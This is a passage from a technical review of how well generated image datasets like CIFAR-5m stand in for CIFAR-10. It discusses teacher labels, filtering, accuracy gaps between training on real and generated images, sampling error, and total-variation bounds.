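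| With generated images, 74.47% accurate teacher | 58.15% | 59.83% |
| With generated images, 95.68% accurate teacher | 60.73% | 63.58% |

Adding generated images helped even when the teacher that labelled them was wrong on a quarter of real test images. The weak labels cost the larger network 3.8 points and the smaller one 2.6, perhaps because the larger network had enough capacity to learn the teacher's mistakes. Unrealistic images also helped. Gowal and colleagues made extremely blurry images by sampling from a simple statistical fit to each class, and mixing these with real images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points.

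These results are encouraging for training more robust classifiers, but they only weakly support using the same labels in a stand-in set. Adversarial training benefits so much from extra data that it can improve a classifier even when many of the labels are wrong. In a stand-in set, wrong labels change the task the researcher is trying to reproduce, even if the final classifier is better.

Later work on adversarial training largely stopped using teachers to label images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a class-conditional version of EDM and took the class given to the generator as the label. With a million generated images, the smaller WideResNet reached about 63.4% robust accuracy, compared with 60.73% in the earlier work. It isn't clear how much the labels contributed, because the generator was also better and a classifier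 had selected the clearest images.

In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) still use the images released by Wang and colleagues for their CIFAR-10 experiments, and they describe the 2023 recipe as the state of the art. They also train the classifier to produce features similar to the diffusion model's internal ones. This improves robustness, but it would not suit a stand-in set, because real photographs come with nothing comparable.

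### Choosing a teacher and deciding which images to keep

The published recipes for CIFAR-10 differ in where the labels come from and in which images they discard.

| Images | Source of labels | Accuracy on real test images | Outside data | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m | BiT | 98.5% | ImageNet-21k | None described |
| Sehwag and colleagues | LaNet | 99.0% | None | Drops images on which two classifiers disagree and both are unsure |
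| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet | 95.68% | None | None for diffusion images |
| Wang and colleagues | Class given to the generator | Not applicable | None | Keeps the top 20% per class in the set of one million |

A stronger teacher should make fewer mistakes, and the results with the 74.47% teacher show that this can matter. The choice seems to matter less among good teachers. Sehwag and colleagues found only slight differences in their final networks when they switched between BiT, SplitNet and LaNet. Accuracy on real test images is also a limited guide at this level, since the three teachers' accuracies differ by half a point, while their labels differ on up to 10% of generated images.

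A teacher's labels can also carry information from outside the dataset being copied. Sehwag and colleagues rejected BiT's labels because BiT had learned from ImageNet and they wanted results that depended on CIFAR-10 alone. They lost no accuracy by doing so, because LaNet was the most accurate of the three teachers and had learned only from the CIFAR-10 training images. CIFAR-5m, by contrast, contains some information from millions of other photographs. This shouldn't matter much when a researcher compares two networks that both learn from CIFAR-5m, since both get the same labels.

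The teacher's own training could matter for research on pre-training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that networks did better on CIFAR-5m if they had first trained on ImageNet. This is probably true of real images as well, but the teacher had also learned from ImageNet. Its labels may therefore be unusually easy for a network pre-trained on ImageNet to predict, and CIFAR-5m could exaggerate the benefit. Repeating the experiment with LaNet's labels on the same images would test this. A teacher with a very different architecture would also be worth trying, since BiT is a ResNet and its labels may be easier for other ResNets to predict.

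Outside data can also enter through the generator and have a large effect. Wang and colleagues trained one generator on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and used another trained on all of ImageNet. A classifier trained with images from the first reached 53.62% ordinary accuracy on TinyImageNet, compared with 65.19% for the second. The two runs also mixed real and generated images in different proportions, but a gap of more than 11 points is hard to explain that way. CIFAR-5m's generator was trained only on CIFAR-10, so outside data enters that dataset only through its labels.

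Discarding images with uncertain labels had little effect in the one direct test. Sehwag and colleagues used a deliberately mild rule, dropping an image only if LaNet and SplitNet disagreed about its label and both assigned their predicted label less than 90% probability. This raised robust accuracy by 0.1 points.

Stricter filters can noticeably change the distribution. For two generators that weren't diffusion models, Gowal and colleagues made five million images with each and kept the 100,000 with the highest scores in each class. The FID of one generator's images improved from 36.88 to 26.44, while the other's worsened from 11.07 to 13.78. Keeping only images the teacher is confident about can remove failures, but it can also remove variety. It also makes a stand-in set easier, because the images a teacher is unsure about are often the ones students get wrong, so error rates would fall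 even if no network had improved.

If some filtering is necessary, selecting for realism would be better than selecting for a clear class. Sehwag and colleagues trained a network to tell real images from generated ones even after small deliberate changes to the pixels, and used its scores to sort six million generated images into ten groups. They then trained a separate classifier on each group together with the real images. Robust accuracy was up to 4 points higher with the group scored most realistic than with the group scored least realistic. A realistic image can pass this filter even if its class is hard to recognize, although the network's scores may have biases of their own.

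Class balance is the easiest property to check. CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, but an unconditional generator may not produce equal numbers of each class, and the teacher's mistakes can shift the counts further. Sehwag and colleagues found that LaNet's labels for their diffusion images were almost evenly spread over the ten classes. In a set of six million images, chance would typically move a class by about 700 from the expected 600,000, so a much larger imbalance would probably come from the generator or the teacher.

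Gowal and colleagues made the counts equal by generating images until they had 100,000 with each label. But the number of images labelled as cats can differ from the number that show cats. If the teacher tends to label unclear animals as cats, the set will have too few real-looking cats, and the equal counts will hide the shortage.

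## Measuring the accuracy gap

To measure the combined effect of the generator's faults and the teacher's mistakes, researchers train the same architecture on real and on generated images and compare the error rates. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take equal numbers of real and generated training images.
2. Train one network on each set, with the same architecture, optimiser settings and number of passes.
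3. Test both networks on two sets of unseen images, one real and one generated.
4. Repeat with new random seeds and average the results.

Each architecture is trained once on real images and once on generated images, and both trained networks are tested on real and generated images, which gives four error rates per architecture. The training-source gap is the error on real test images after training on generated images, minus the error on the same test images after training on real ones. The test-source gap is one network's error on generated test images minus its error on real test images.

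The real and generated training sets must be the same size. A generator can supply any number of images, and comparing five million generated images with 50,000 real ones would mix the effects of source and quantity. The generator also must not have been trained on the real test images, because it could reproduce them in the training set of the network that learns from generated images.

### Train on synthetic, test on real

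The procedure comes from research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator in which one network makes examples and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017) wanted to produce artificial patient records that hospitals could share without exposing real patients. Such records are hard to judge by eye, so the researchers trained a classifier on generated records and measured its accuracy on real ones. They called this "train on synthetic, test on real", and also tried the reverse, "train on real, test on synthetic".

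One experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a generator that produced each digit as a sequence of rows. A classifier trained and tested on real digits was 99.1% accurate. Training on generated digits and testing on real ones gave 97.5%, while training on real digits and testing on generated ones gave 98.8%.

Hyland and colleagues considered training on generated images and testing on real ones more informative than the reverse, which can miss a serious fault. Suppose a generator only ever makes one perfect picture of each digit. A classifier trained on real digits would score 100% on those ten pictures, but a classifier trained on them would learn very little about how handwriting varies.

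Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, applied the same two tests to images. GAN-train is the accuracy on real images of a classifier trained on generated ones, and GAN-test is the accuracy on generated images of a classifier trained on real ones. On CIFAR-10, their best GAN had a GAN-train score of 82.2% and a GAN-test score of 87.3%, when a classifier trained and tested on real images reached 92.8%. (Classification Accuracy Score, which a later section covers, is essentially GAN-train for ImageNet.)

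To find out which flaws affect each score, Shmelkov and colleagues damaged real CIFAR-10 images in known ways and treated them as if a generator had made them. Replacing up to 20% of the pixels in each image with black or white dots barely changed GAN-train, but GAN-test fell from 82% to 15%. Keeping only some of the images lowered GAN-train and left GAN-test unchanged. They also added mild noise to all the images and compared the full set with a subset of 5,000. GAN-train was 91% for the full set and 80% for the subset, while GAN-test was 95% for both. The FID rose only slightly, from 27.1 to 29.6.

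GAN-test mostly measures realism, while GAN-train is more sensitive to variety. Unrealistic images and mixed-up classes can also lower the GAN-train score, so a low score doesn't prove a lack of variety.

A very high GAN-test score can be a bad sign too. Shmelkov and colleagues warn that a score well above the accuracy on real test images suggests that the generator has memorised its training set. *EPSVec* (2026), a study of generated text, gives another possible reason for a high score. Several text generators scored much higher on this test than real text did, probably because each generated text obviously belonged to one class, while real restaurant reviews, for example, often mix praise with complaints.

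Training only on generated data is also a harder test than adding generated data to real data. *EMGFlow* (2026), which generated electrical muscle signals, explains that a classifier trained on a mixture can still learn roughly where the classes lie from the real examples, so even a mediocre generator can help. Its generator was competitive with strong diffusion models when the researchers mixed real and generated signals, but had a clearer lead when they trained the classifier only on generated signals.

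Computer vision researchers now usually assess a synthetic dataset by training a model on it and testing that model on real data, which *SDQM* (2025) calls the established method. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) used this test on text-to-image models and found that newer ones make better-looking images but worse training data.

### The CIFAR-5m error rates

Nakkiran and colleagues published all four error rates for two networks. They trained a ResNet18 with standard random changes to the training images, and a larger WideResNet28-10 with cutout, which hides a random square of each image. Each training run used 50,000 images from one source, and the error rates are averages over five runs.

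| Network | Training images | Error on CIFAR-10 test images | Error on CIFAR-5m test images | Test-source gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 9.6% | +4.6 points |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-5m | 11.0% | 10.6% | −0.4 points |
| WideResNet28-10 with cutout | CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 9.1% | +5.9 points |
| WideResNet28-10 with cutout | CIFAR-5m | 8.8% | 9.7% | +0.9 points |

The training-source gap is 11.0 − 5.0 = 6.0 points for the ResNet18 and 8.8 − 3.2 = 5.6 points for the WideResNet. Replacing the real training images with generated ones multiplies the error on photographs by 2.2 for the ResNet18 and by 2.75 for the WideResNet.

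A researcher who trained only on CIFAR-5m could easily miss the accuracy gap. The ResNet18 trained on generated images has an error rate of 10.6% on new generated images and 11.0% on photographs, so it seems to transfer almost perfectly. The gap appears only when these results are compared with the 5.0% error rate of the same architecture trained on real images.

The networks trained on real images also do better on the generated test images, by 1.0 points for the ResNet18 and 0.6 for the WideResNet. This is surprising because the networks trained on CIFAR-5m learned from the same distribution as those test images, with labels from the same teacher. They should do better on this test set given unlimited training images, but with 50,000, real images seem to be better training data even for predicting the teacher's labels on generated images.

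Training on generated images instead of photographs lowers the two networks' accuracy by 6.0 and 5.6 points on photographs, but by 1.0 and 0.6 points on generated images, a difference of 5.0 points for each network. Poorer training material alone can't easily explain this difference, because it should lower accuracy about equally on both test sets. Part of the training-source gap may come from a mismatch, with the networks learning things about generated images that don't hold for photographs. Alternatively, the CIFAR-5m test set may shrink all differences between networks.

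There is good evidence that testing on CIFAR-5m shrinks the differences between models. The four error rates range from 3.2% to 11.0% on real test images, but only from 9.1% to 10.6% on CIFAR-5m. The ResNet18 trained on real images and the WideResNet trained on generated ones have error rates of 5.0% and 8.8% on real test images, compared with 9.6% and 9.7% on CIFAR-5m.

Switching from the ResNet18 to the WideResNet with cutout reduces the error by 36% when the training and test images are both real, from 5.0% to 3.2%. When both are generated, it reduces the error by only about 8%, from 10.6% to 9.7%. A researcher using only CIFAR-5m would correctly conclude that the WideResNet setup is better but would greatly underestimate its advantage on real images.

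The improvement seems to shrink mostly because of the generated test images. With generated training images and real test images, the stronger setup lowers the error by 2.2 points, from 11.0% to 8.8%, slightly more than the 1.8 points it gains with real training images. The benefit remains after training on CIFAR-5m, but little of it appears on the CIFAR-5m test set. The network and the use of cutout changed together, so it's unclear from the table which one helped.

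Networks trained on real images make more errors on CIFAR-5m, but this doesn't prove that its images are unrealistic. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) collected new photographs for CIFAR-10 by following the original procedure closely, and existing classifiers lost 3% to 15% accuracy on them. The test-source gaps of 4.6 and 5.9 points are within that range.

Each point of improvement on the original test set corresponded to more than one point on the new photographs. On CIFAR-5m, however, the better of the two networks trained on real images leads by only 0.5 points, down from 1.8 on the original test set. Two networks are weak evidence, but the result suggests that CIFAR-5m isn't just a harder set of photographs. Wrong or arbitrary labels would shrink the lead in this way, because a better network is little better at predicting them.

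### Sampling error

A different 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would give slightly different error rates. For an error rate p measured on n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 10,000 test images, the standard error is 0.22 points for an error rate of 5.0% and 0.31 points for 11.0%. Averaging over five runs only partly reduces it, because every run uses the same test images. If the two error rates are treated as independent, the standard error of the ResNet18's training-source gap is √(0.22² + 0.31²) ≈ 0.4 points. The true figure is probably lower, because both networks are tested on the same images and tend to misclassify the same ones. A gap of 6.0 points is therefore far too large to be chance, but the difference between 6.0 and 5.6 is too small to interpret.

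The sampling error is much smaller for the generated images. If Nakkiran and colleagues used all of their roughly one million test images, the standard error is about 0.03 points.

Training is also partly random, because the network's starting parameters and the order of the images differ between runs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. The standard deviation of its test accuracy was 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. Using a single run per training source could therefore distort the gap noticeably. Averaging five runs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.07 points.

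Most of this luck depends on the particular test images. Jordan split the test set in two and found that the runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. He estimated that the standard deviation across runs would be just 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of CIFAR-10 test images.

Accuracy varies more between runs when the training and test images come from different distributions. For networks trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimated a standard deviation of 0.034 points on the distribution of ordinary ImageNet test images, but 0.257 points on the distribution of ImageNet-Sketch, a deliberately different test set. The two mismatched figures for each CIFAR-5m network, such as the 11.0% for the ResNet18, may be less stable for the same reason. Averaging five runs would reduce even a standard deviation of 0.3 points to 0.13, so this variation wouldn't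 change the main findings.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. After training on generated images, the ResNet18 has a test-source gap of −0.4 points, which is about one standard error from zero, so its error rates on the two test sources may well be equal. The WideResNet's gap of +0.9 points is about three standard errors from zero and probably reflects a true difference. On generated test images, the networks trained on real images have advantages of 1.0 and 0.6 points. Both advantages probably reflect true differences if the test used all one million images, but if it used only 10,000, the 0.6-point advantage could be due to chance.

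These calculations don't account for variation in the generator or the teacher. The runs repeat only the classifier's training, while all the generated images come from one trained diffusion model and all the labels from one teacher. A second diffusion model trained with the same code might produce a somewhat larger or smaller gap, and nobody has measured how much the gap would vary for CIFAR-5m.

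### Causes, classes and other architectures

A training-source gap of 6.0 points amounts to 600 extra errors on the 10,000 real test images. Finding out what caused them takes further experiments, such as relabelling the images or changing the generator.

The extra errors may also be spread unevenly across classes. Each class has 1,000 test images, so 600 extra errors could mean 60 more in every class, or 600 more among the cats and none elsewhere. These two cases would have quite different consequences for a study of how networks learn to separate animals from vehicles. The 600 is also a net figure. If the network trained on generated images gets 200 images right that the other gets wrong, it must get 800 wrong that the other gets right. Publishing the errors for each class, and which classes the networks confuse, would resolve much of this uncertainty and take almost no extra work.

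The gap can also change a great deal with the architecture. Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2017), in *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, trained two classifiers to tell whether a face was smiling, on either real photographs or faces from a GAN. They then tested both on real photographs:

| Classifier | Accuracy after real training | Accuracy after generated training | Training-source gap |
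|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 85.6% | 83.4% | 2.2 points |
| 32-layer ResNet | 92.4% | 65.3% | 27.1 points |

Both rows use the same generated faces. The linear model, which can't learn fine detail, lost little accuracy. The ResNet fitted its generated training images perfectly but then did far worse on photographs than the linear model. The faces came from an early GAN, and the effect is unlikely to be as strong with diffusion models. Still, the results show that a training-source gap depends on both the images and the network.

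The ranking of generators depends less on the choice of classifier than the size of the gap does. Santurkar and colleagues tried other networks and found that the relative performance of the GANs followed the same trends. Shmelkov and colleagues repeated their test on CIFAR-100 with random forests, which combine many decision trees and work very differently from neural networks. Accuracy for the best GAN fell from 45.0% to 15.2%, but the four GANs ranked in the same order.

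The CIFAR-5m table covers only two networks, both residual networks like the teacher. The gap could be much larger or smaller than 6 points for a vision transformer or a plain fully connected network. Nakkiran and colleagues use both architectures in their main experiments, so it would be useful to have error rates on real photographs for these networks too.

### A lower bound on the distance between the distributions

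The test-source gap has a second use, as a limit on how similar the two distributions can be. Let P be the distribution of real labelled images and Q the distribution of generated ones. In symbols, their total variation distance is

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Now take any classifier f, and let A be the event that f gets an image wrong, meaning that its prediction f(x) differs from the label y. Then P(A) is the classifier's error rate on real images and Q(A) is its error rate on generated ones. Since no event can have a larger difference than the maximum,

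|error of f on generated images − error of f on real images| ≤ TV(P, Q)

So the absolute value of any classifier's test-source gap is a lower bound on the total variation distance. The same argument works for soft-error or any other loss between 0 and 1.

The WideResNet trained on real images has the largest gap in the CIFAR-5m table. This gap gives TV(P, Q) ≥ 0.091 − 0.032 = 0.059, or about 0.055 after allowing two standard errors for sampling. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, interpret a bound like this as the smallest share of samples that point to a difference between the distributions, which is about 6% here.

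The ResNet18 trained on generated images gives a lower bound of only 0.004. This is consistent with the 0.059, because a classifier can have equal error rates on two very different sets of images, so a lower bound near zero doesn't show that the sets are similar.

The true distance is probably much larger than 0.059. A different event often gives a better bound, such as the event that a network trained to tell real images from generated ones calls an image real. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, show that if such a network has error rate R on an equal mix of the two kinds of image, then

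TV(P, Q) ≥ 1 − 2R

The bound rises from 0 for guessing (R = 0.5) to 1 for perfect detection. Sehwag and colleagues found that a small four-layer network could tell real images from generated ones with nearly 100% accuracy for every generator they selected, including diffusion models. An accuracy of 99% would imply a distance of at least 0.98. The network used only the images, but the bound also holds for labelled images because adding labels can't reduce the distance.

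If CIFAR-5m is as easy to detect, the total variation distance barely limits how much a classifier's error rates on real and generated images can differ. A distance of 0.98 would allow a gap of up to 98 points, and classifiers like the one Odunlami and colleagues designed to fail exploit that. For the normally trained networks in the table, the gap is at most 5.9 points. The total variation distance counts every detectable difference between the images, including faint traces in the pixels that may not matter for telling a frog from a truck.

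The weaker bound from ordinary classifiers may therefore be more useful for comparing generators. Sehwag and colleagues point out that when a detector identifies every generator's images almost perfectly, its results can't show which generator is closest to the real images. A test-source gap reflects only differences that change a classifier's accuracy.

### Does the bound predict usefulness?

In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song tested whether this bound predicts how much generated images help a classifier. They used six datasets and four generators: a variational autoencoder (VAE), DDPM, a continuous-time diffusion model (VP-SDE), and flow matching, a related method that moves noise towards images along straight paths. They trained each generator only on the classifier's training images. They then added 0.2 to 8 generated images per real image and trained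 four architectures on the mixtures.

For each generator, they measured the test-source gaps of 36 classifiers on about 5,000 new generated images and used the largest gap as the estimated bound. DermaMNIST and BloodMNIST contain medical images of skin lesions and blood cells, respectively, and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing.

| Dataset | VAE | DDPM | VP-SDE | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
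| MNIST | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| DermaMNIST | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| BloodMNIST | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Generators with a larger bound tended to help less on five of the six datasets. The pattern is clearest on the two CIFAR sets. With one generated image per real image, the VAE's images lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.4 points on average over the four architectures, while the other three generators' images raised it by 2.4 to 2.6 points. On CIFAR-100, the VAE's images lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and images from VP-SDE, which had the smallest bound, raised it the most, by 4.7 points.

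On MNIST, the bound was arguably a better guide than FID to how much the images would lower accuracy. The VAE had by far the worst FID (20.9, compared with 3.0 to 8.0 for the others), but its bound was among the lowest and its images barely lowered accuracy. DDPM had a good FID of 5.0 and a bound of 0.13, and its images lowered accuracy the most, though only by about 0.2 points.

The bound did not predict which generator would help most on Fashion-MNIST. VP-SDE had the largest bound but also the largest average gain with one generated image per real one, 0.35 points. DDPM had a smaller bound and gained only 0.04. These differences are small and the four bounds are close together, so this was a weak test of the bound.

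The bound fails more seriously on DermaMNIST, where it was 0.40 for both the VAE and DDPM even though their images had very different effects on accuracy. With eight generated images per real one, the VAE's images raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, and DDPM's lowered it by 3.7.

DermaMNIST also shows how loose the bound can be. One class makes up 66.9% of its real test images but only 14.3% of the generated ones, because Kua and Song generated equal numbers for all seven classes. Taking "the image belongs to this class" as the event A gives a distance of at least 0.669 − 0.143 ≈ 0.53. Counting labels therefore gives a tighter bound than any of the classifiers, whose bounds range from 0.21 to 0.40.

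The bound also depended on the size of the generator's training set. When DDPM learned from only a fifth of the training images, its bound rose from 0.10 to 0.28 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.17 to 0.50 on CIFAR-100.

These bounds are not directly comparable with the 0.059 for CIFAR-5m. Taking the largest of 36 gaps gives a higher figure than using a handful of networks, and Kua and Song's DDPM had a much worse FID than the published model. Kua and Song also point out that the bounds and the accuracy gains share some test errors, which could create part of the relation between them.

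The study's main limitation for judging stand-in sets is that it added generated images to real ones and never replaced the real ones. *EMGFlow* found that a generator's advantage can differ considerably when the training set contains no real images. Adding images also increased the number of training steps, because the number of passes stayed fixed. Cropping, flipping and otherwise altering real photographs produced most of the largest gains with the same number of steps.

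The bound also gives one number per generator, although how much the generated images help depends heavily on the network. With eight DDPM images added per real one, a ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.5% to 91.9%, while a ResNet-18 trained on the same mixture went from 94.9% to 94.7%.

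## Finding the causes of the gap

A network trained on CIFAR-5m makes about 6 points more errors on photographs than one trained on CIFAR-10, and several different faults could produce such a gap. There are four main candidates:

- Missing unusual images: the generator rarely or never makes some kinds of picture that the real dataset contains, such as a car in the sea.
- Artefacts: the generator leaves traces in the pixels, such as unnatural fine texture.
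- Ambiguous images: some pictures don't clearly belong to any one class.
- Bad labels: the teacher picks the wrong class, or separates two classes in a way that a student can't learn from 50,000 examples.

### The pattern each cause would leave

The table gives the likely effect of each fault on its own, compared with the error rate of a network trained and tested on real images.

| Cause | Trained on real, tested on generated | Trained on generated, tested on real | Trained and tested on generated |
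|---|---|---|---|
| Missing unusual images | Fewer errors | More errors | Fewer errors |
| Artefacts | More errors | More errors if the network relies on them | About the same or fewer |
| Ambiguous images | More errors | Slightly more errors | More errors |
| Bad labels | More errors | More errors | More errors, unless the mistakes follow a simple rule |

Ambiguous images and bad labels have almost the same effect, because in both cases the networks fail to predict the teacher's label. The four error rates alone aren't enough to tell the two causes apart.

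CIFAR-5m doesn't fit any single row. Both ResNet18s make many errors on its test images, which suggests ambiguity or bad labels. Random label mistakes can't be the only fault, because they would make both networks do worse on generated test images than on photographs by a similar amount. The network trained on photographs does 4.6 points worse, while the one trained on generated images does 0.4 points better. Something must also make photographs harder for the second network, which could be missing images, artefacts, or teacher mistakes regular enough for the network to learn.

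### Rebuilding real photographs

Yamaguchi and Fukuda (2023), in *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets*, studied the gap without a teacher model. They generated images with a class-conditional EDM trained on CIFAR-10 and used the class given to the generator as the label. For the fully generated set, they started from pure noise. They also made partly generated images by adding noise to real photographs for some of the model's 100 steps and then letting the model remove it. After a few steps of noise, the photograph's layout survives and the model redraws the details, but less of the photograph remains as the number of steps increases.

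They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on each set and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images.

| Steps of noise before restoring | Accuracy on real test images | Loss compared with real training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (real images) | 89.52% | None |
| 30 | 88.84% | 0.68 points |
| 50 | 87.41% | 2.11 points |
| 70 | 85.76% | 3.76 points |
| 100 (fully generated) | 84.15% | 5.37 points |

Most of the accuracy loss comes after the first 30 steps, which is some evidence against artefacts in the fine detail as the cause. If Yamaguchi and Fukuda used EDM's standard noise schedule, the noise at step 30 is more than half as strong as the variation in the images, so the model has to redraw much of the fine texture. Yet accuracy falls by only 0.68 points. This evidence isn't conclusive, because what remains of the photograph may help the model produce more realistic detail than it would alone.

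Other measurements suggest that unusual images are missing from the generated data. Recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones in a pre-trained network's feature space, dropped markedly as the number of steps rose. Precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, also fell, and the FID got worse.

Yamaguchi and Fukuda then ran a classifier trained on photographs on the generated images and measured the entropy of its output, −Σ p(c) · log p(c). Entropy is zero when the classifier puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads probability equally across all classes. Entropy fell as the number of steps rose, so the classifier's predictions were more confident for generated images than for real ones. A plot of the classifier's features showed the generated images clustered near the middle of the real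 distribution, with few at its edges. Trucks restored after 50 steps still appeared in areas where fully generated trucks were scarce.

The study also looked for artefacts by training a detector to tell real images from generated ones. For EDM images, the detector was right 56.15% of the time using pixels and 58.91% using frequencies. For images from StyleGAN3, a GAN, it was right 89.56% and 53.62% of the time, respectively. Yamaguchi and Fukuda conclude that EDM images have almost the same properties as real ones when used as input to a classifier.

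An accuracy of 56% is probably better than chance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) explain how to check this in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. If the two distributions were identical, a detector's accuracy on n held-out images would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). For 10,000 images that is 0.5 points, which puts 56.15% about 12 standard deviations above chance. For 1,000 images, it would be almost four standard deviations above. The two accuracies also imply total variation distances of at least 0.12 and 0.18.

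A stronger detector might find much larger differences. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, a deep network very easily distinguished real images from generated ones, even with recent generators. Yamaguchi and Fukuda's detector results therefore don't rule out artefacts, but they do suggest that any artefacts in the EDM images are less obvious than those in StyleGAN3's.

### Does denoising favour typical images?

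Yamaguchi and Fukuda attribute the crowding to the denoising process. Each step moves the image in the direction that increases its probability density fastest. They argue that many such steps bring images too close to the modes, the peaks of the distribution, and that the random noise added during the process only partly prevents this.

This explanation is incomplete, because an exact sampler makes the same moves and still produces the right distribution. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, the paper that introduced EDM, describe a version with no added noise at all:

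dx/dσ = −σ · ∇ log p(x; σ)

Here σ is the noise level, which falls from a maximum to zero, and ∇ log p(x; σ) is the slope of the log density at that noise level. Suppose the data are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The slope is then −x/(s² + σ²), and the solution is

x = constant · √(s² + σ²)

As σ falls, every point moves towards the mode at 0, which removes the extra spread that the noise introduced. The points start with a standard deviation of √(s² + σ²ₘₐₓ) and finish with one of exactly s, so unusual values are as common as they should be.

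But a trained network only estimates the slope, and small errors can build up. If it overstated the slope by 1% at every noise level, the final standard deviation in this example would be (s/√(s² + σ²ₘₐₓ))^0.01 times its correct value. With EDM's settings of s = 0.5 and σₘₐₓ = 80, that is about 5% too small.

There is some evidence that real networks make errors in this direction. When Karras and colleagues added and removed a lot of extra noise during sampling, the images gradually lost detail. This didn't happen with ideal denoisers computed directly from the data. They suspect that trained networks remove slightly too much noise, because a network that minimises squared error tends to predict something close to an average. But their best CIFAR-10 results used no extra noise, so this effect may matter less for EDM.

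*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) gives another reason to doubt that ordinary sampling ends near the modes. The paper's sampler, designed to find images with high probability density, produced cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary samplers never returned images with densities that high.

Yamaguchi and Fukuda's observation may still be right. They saw the crowding in a classifier's features, where the middle of the truck class contains obvious trucks. Density in pixel space is a different quantity, and blurring an image can raise it. A simpler explanation is that the generator was trained on few examples of each unusual kind of image and learned them badly. This would fit earlier work, which *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises as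 finding that both diffusion models and GANs tend to make too few images from the rare parts of a distribution.

### The content gap

Wang, Schmedding and Huber (2023), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data*, also concluded that unusual images are missing. They distinguish an appearance gap (unrealistic textures), a quality gap (distorted shapes, such as a two-headed fish) and a content gap (missing rare combinations of an object and its attributes or surroundings).

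They compared two generators trained on CIFAR-10: LSGM, an unconditional diffusion model, and StyleGAN-XL, a class-conditional GAN. A WideResNet with 96.21% accuracy labelled the LSGM images. For both generators, they kept only images that the WideResNet assigned to a class with more than 80% probability.

A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on photographs reached 90.27% accuracy on real test images. Training on LSGM images instead gave 85.08%, and training on StyleGAN-XL images gave 72.22%. The network trained on photographs lost little or no accuracy on generated images, correctly classifying 90.09% of the LSGM images and 97.25% of the StyleGAN-XL images. Wang, Schmedding and Huber argue that badly distorted images would have lowered this network's accuracy, so missing content is a better explanation for the gap.

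Their other results fit this view. Networks learned the generated training sets faster than the real one, as if the task were simpler. The classifier trained on photographs also had a loss near zero on most generated images. The photographs that were hardest for networks trained on generated images often showed something rare but plausible, such as a dog in a red hat.

A further test split the LSGM images into an easy half and a hard half by loss, and added each half separately to the real training set. For networks pre-trained on ImageNet, the easy half raised accuracy by 0.19 points and the hard half by 0.70. The generator's less typical images were therefore more useful, though both gains were small.

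The 80% filter weakens the case because it removed many distorted and ambiguous images before the experiments began, which made the study unlikely to find a quality gap. The filter may also have widened the content gap by discarding good but unusual images. Measured recall was 0.65 for LSGM and 0.34 for StyleGAN-XL, which matches the order of the accuracies, but these figures also describe the filtered sets.

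### How much of the gap comes from labels?

Three recipes with different sources of labels give similar training-source gaps on CIFAR-10. All the error rates below are for real test images.

| Images | Source of labels | Error after real training | Error after generated training | Training-source gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | Class given to the generator | 10.5% | 15.9% | 5.4 points |
| LSGM | WideResNet, uncertain images removed | 9.7% | 14.9% | 5.2 points |
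| CIFAR-5m | BiT, no filtering described | 5.0% | 11.0% | 6.0 points |

The EDM gap arose without any teacher, so labels are probably not the whole cause of the CIFAR-5m gap. They could still account for more than the remaining 0.6 points. Yamaguchi and Fukuda's ResNet-18 made twice as many errors as the CIFAR-5m one even after training on photographs, so the two training recipes clearly differ. Generated images raised its error by about half, but more than doubled the error in the CIFAR-5m comparison. EDM also has a better FID than the generator behind CIFAR-5m, which might have made its gap smaller even with identical labels.

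### Why CIFAR-5m is hard when other generated images are easy

In Yamaguchi and Fukuda's study, a classifier trained on photographs made unusually confident predictions on EDM images, but in the CIFAR-5m comparison, a similarly trained classifier made almost twice as many errors on generated images as on real ones. These results may not conflict, because confident predictions can be wrong and Yamaguchi and Fukuda don't report the error rate on their generated images. Still, several other studies have found generated images easy to classify.

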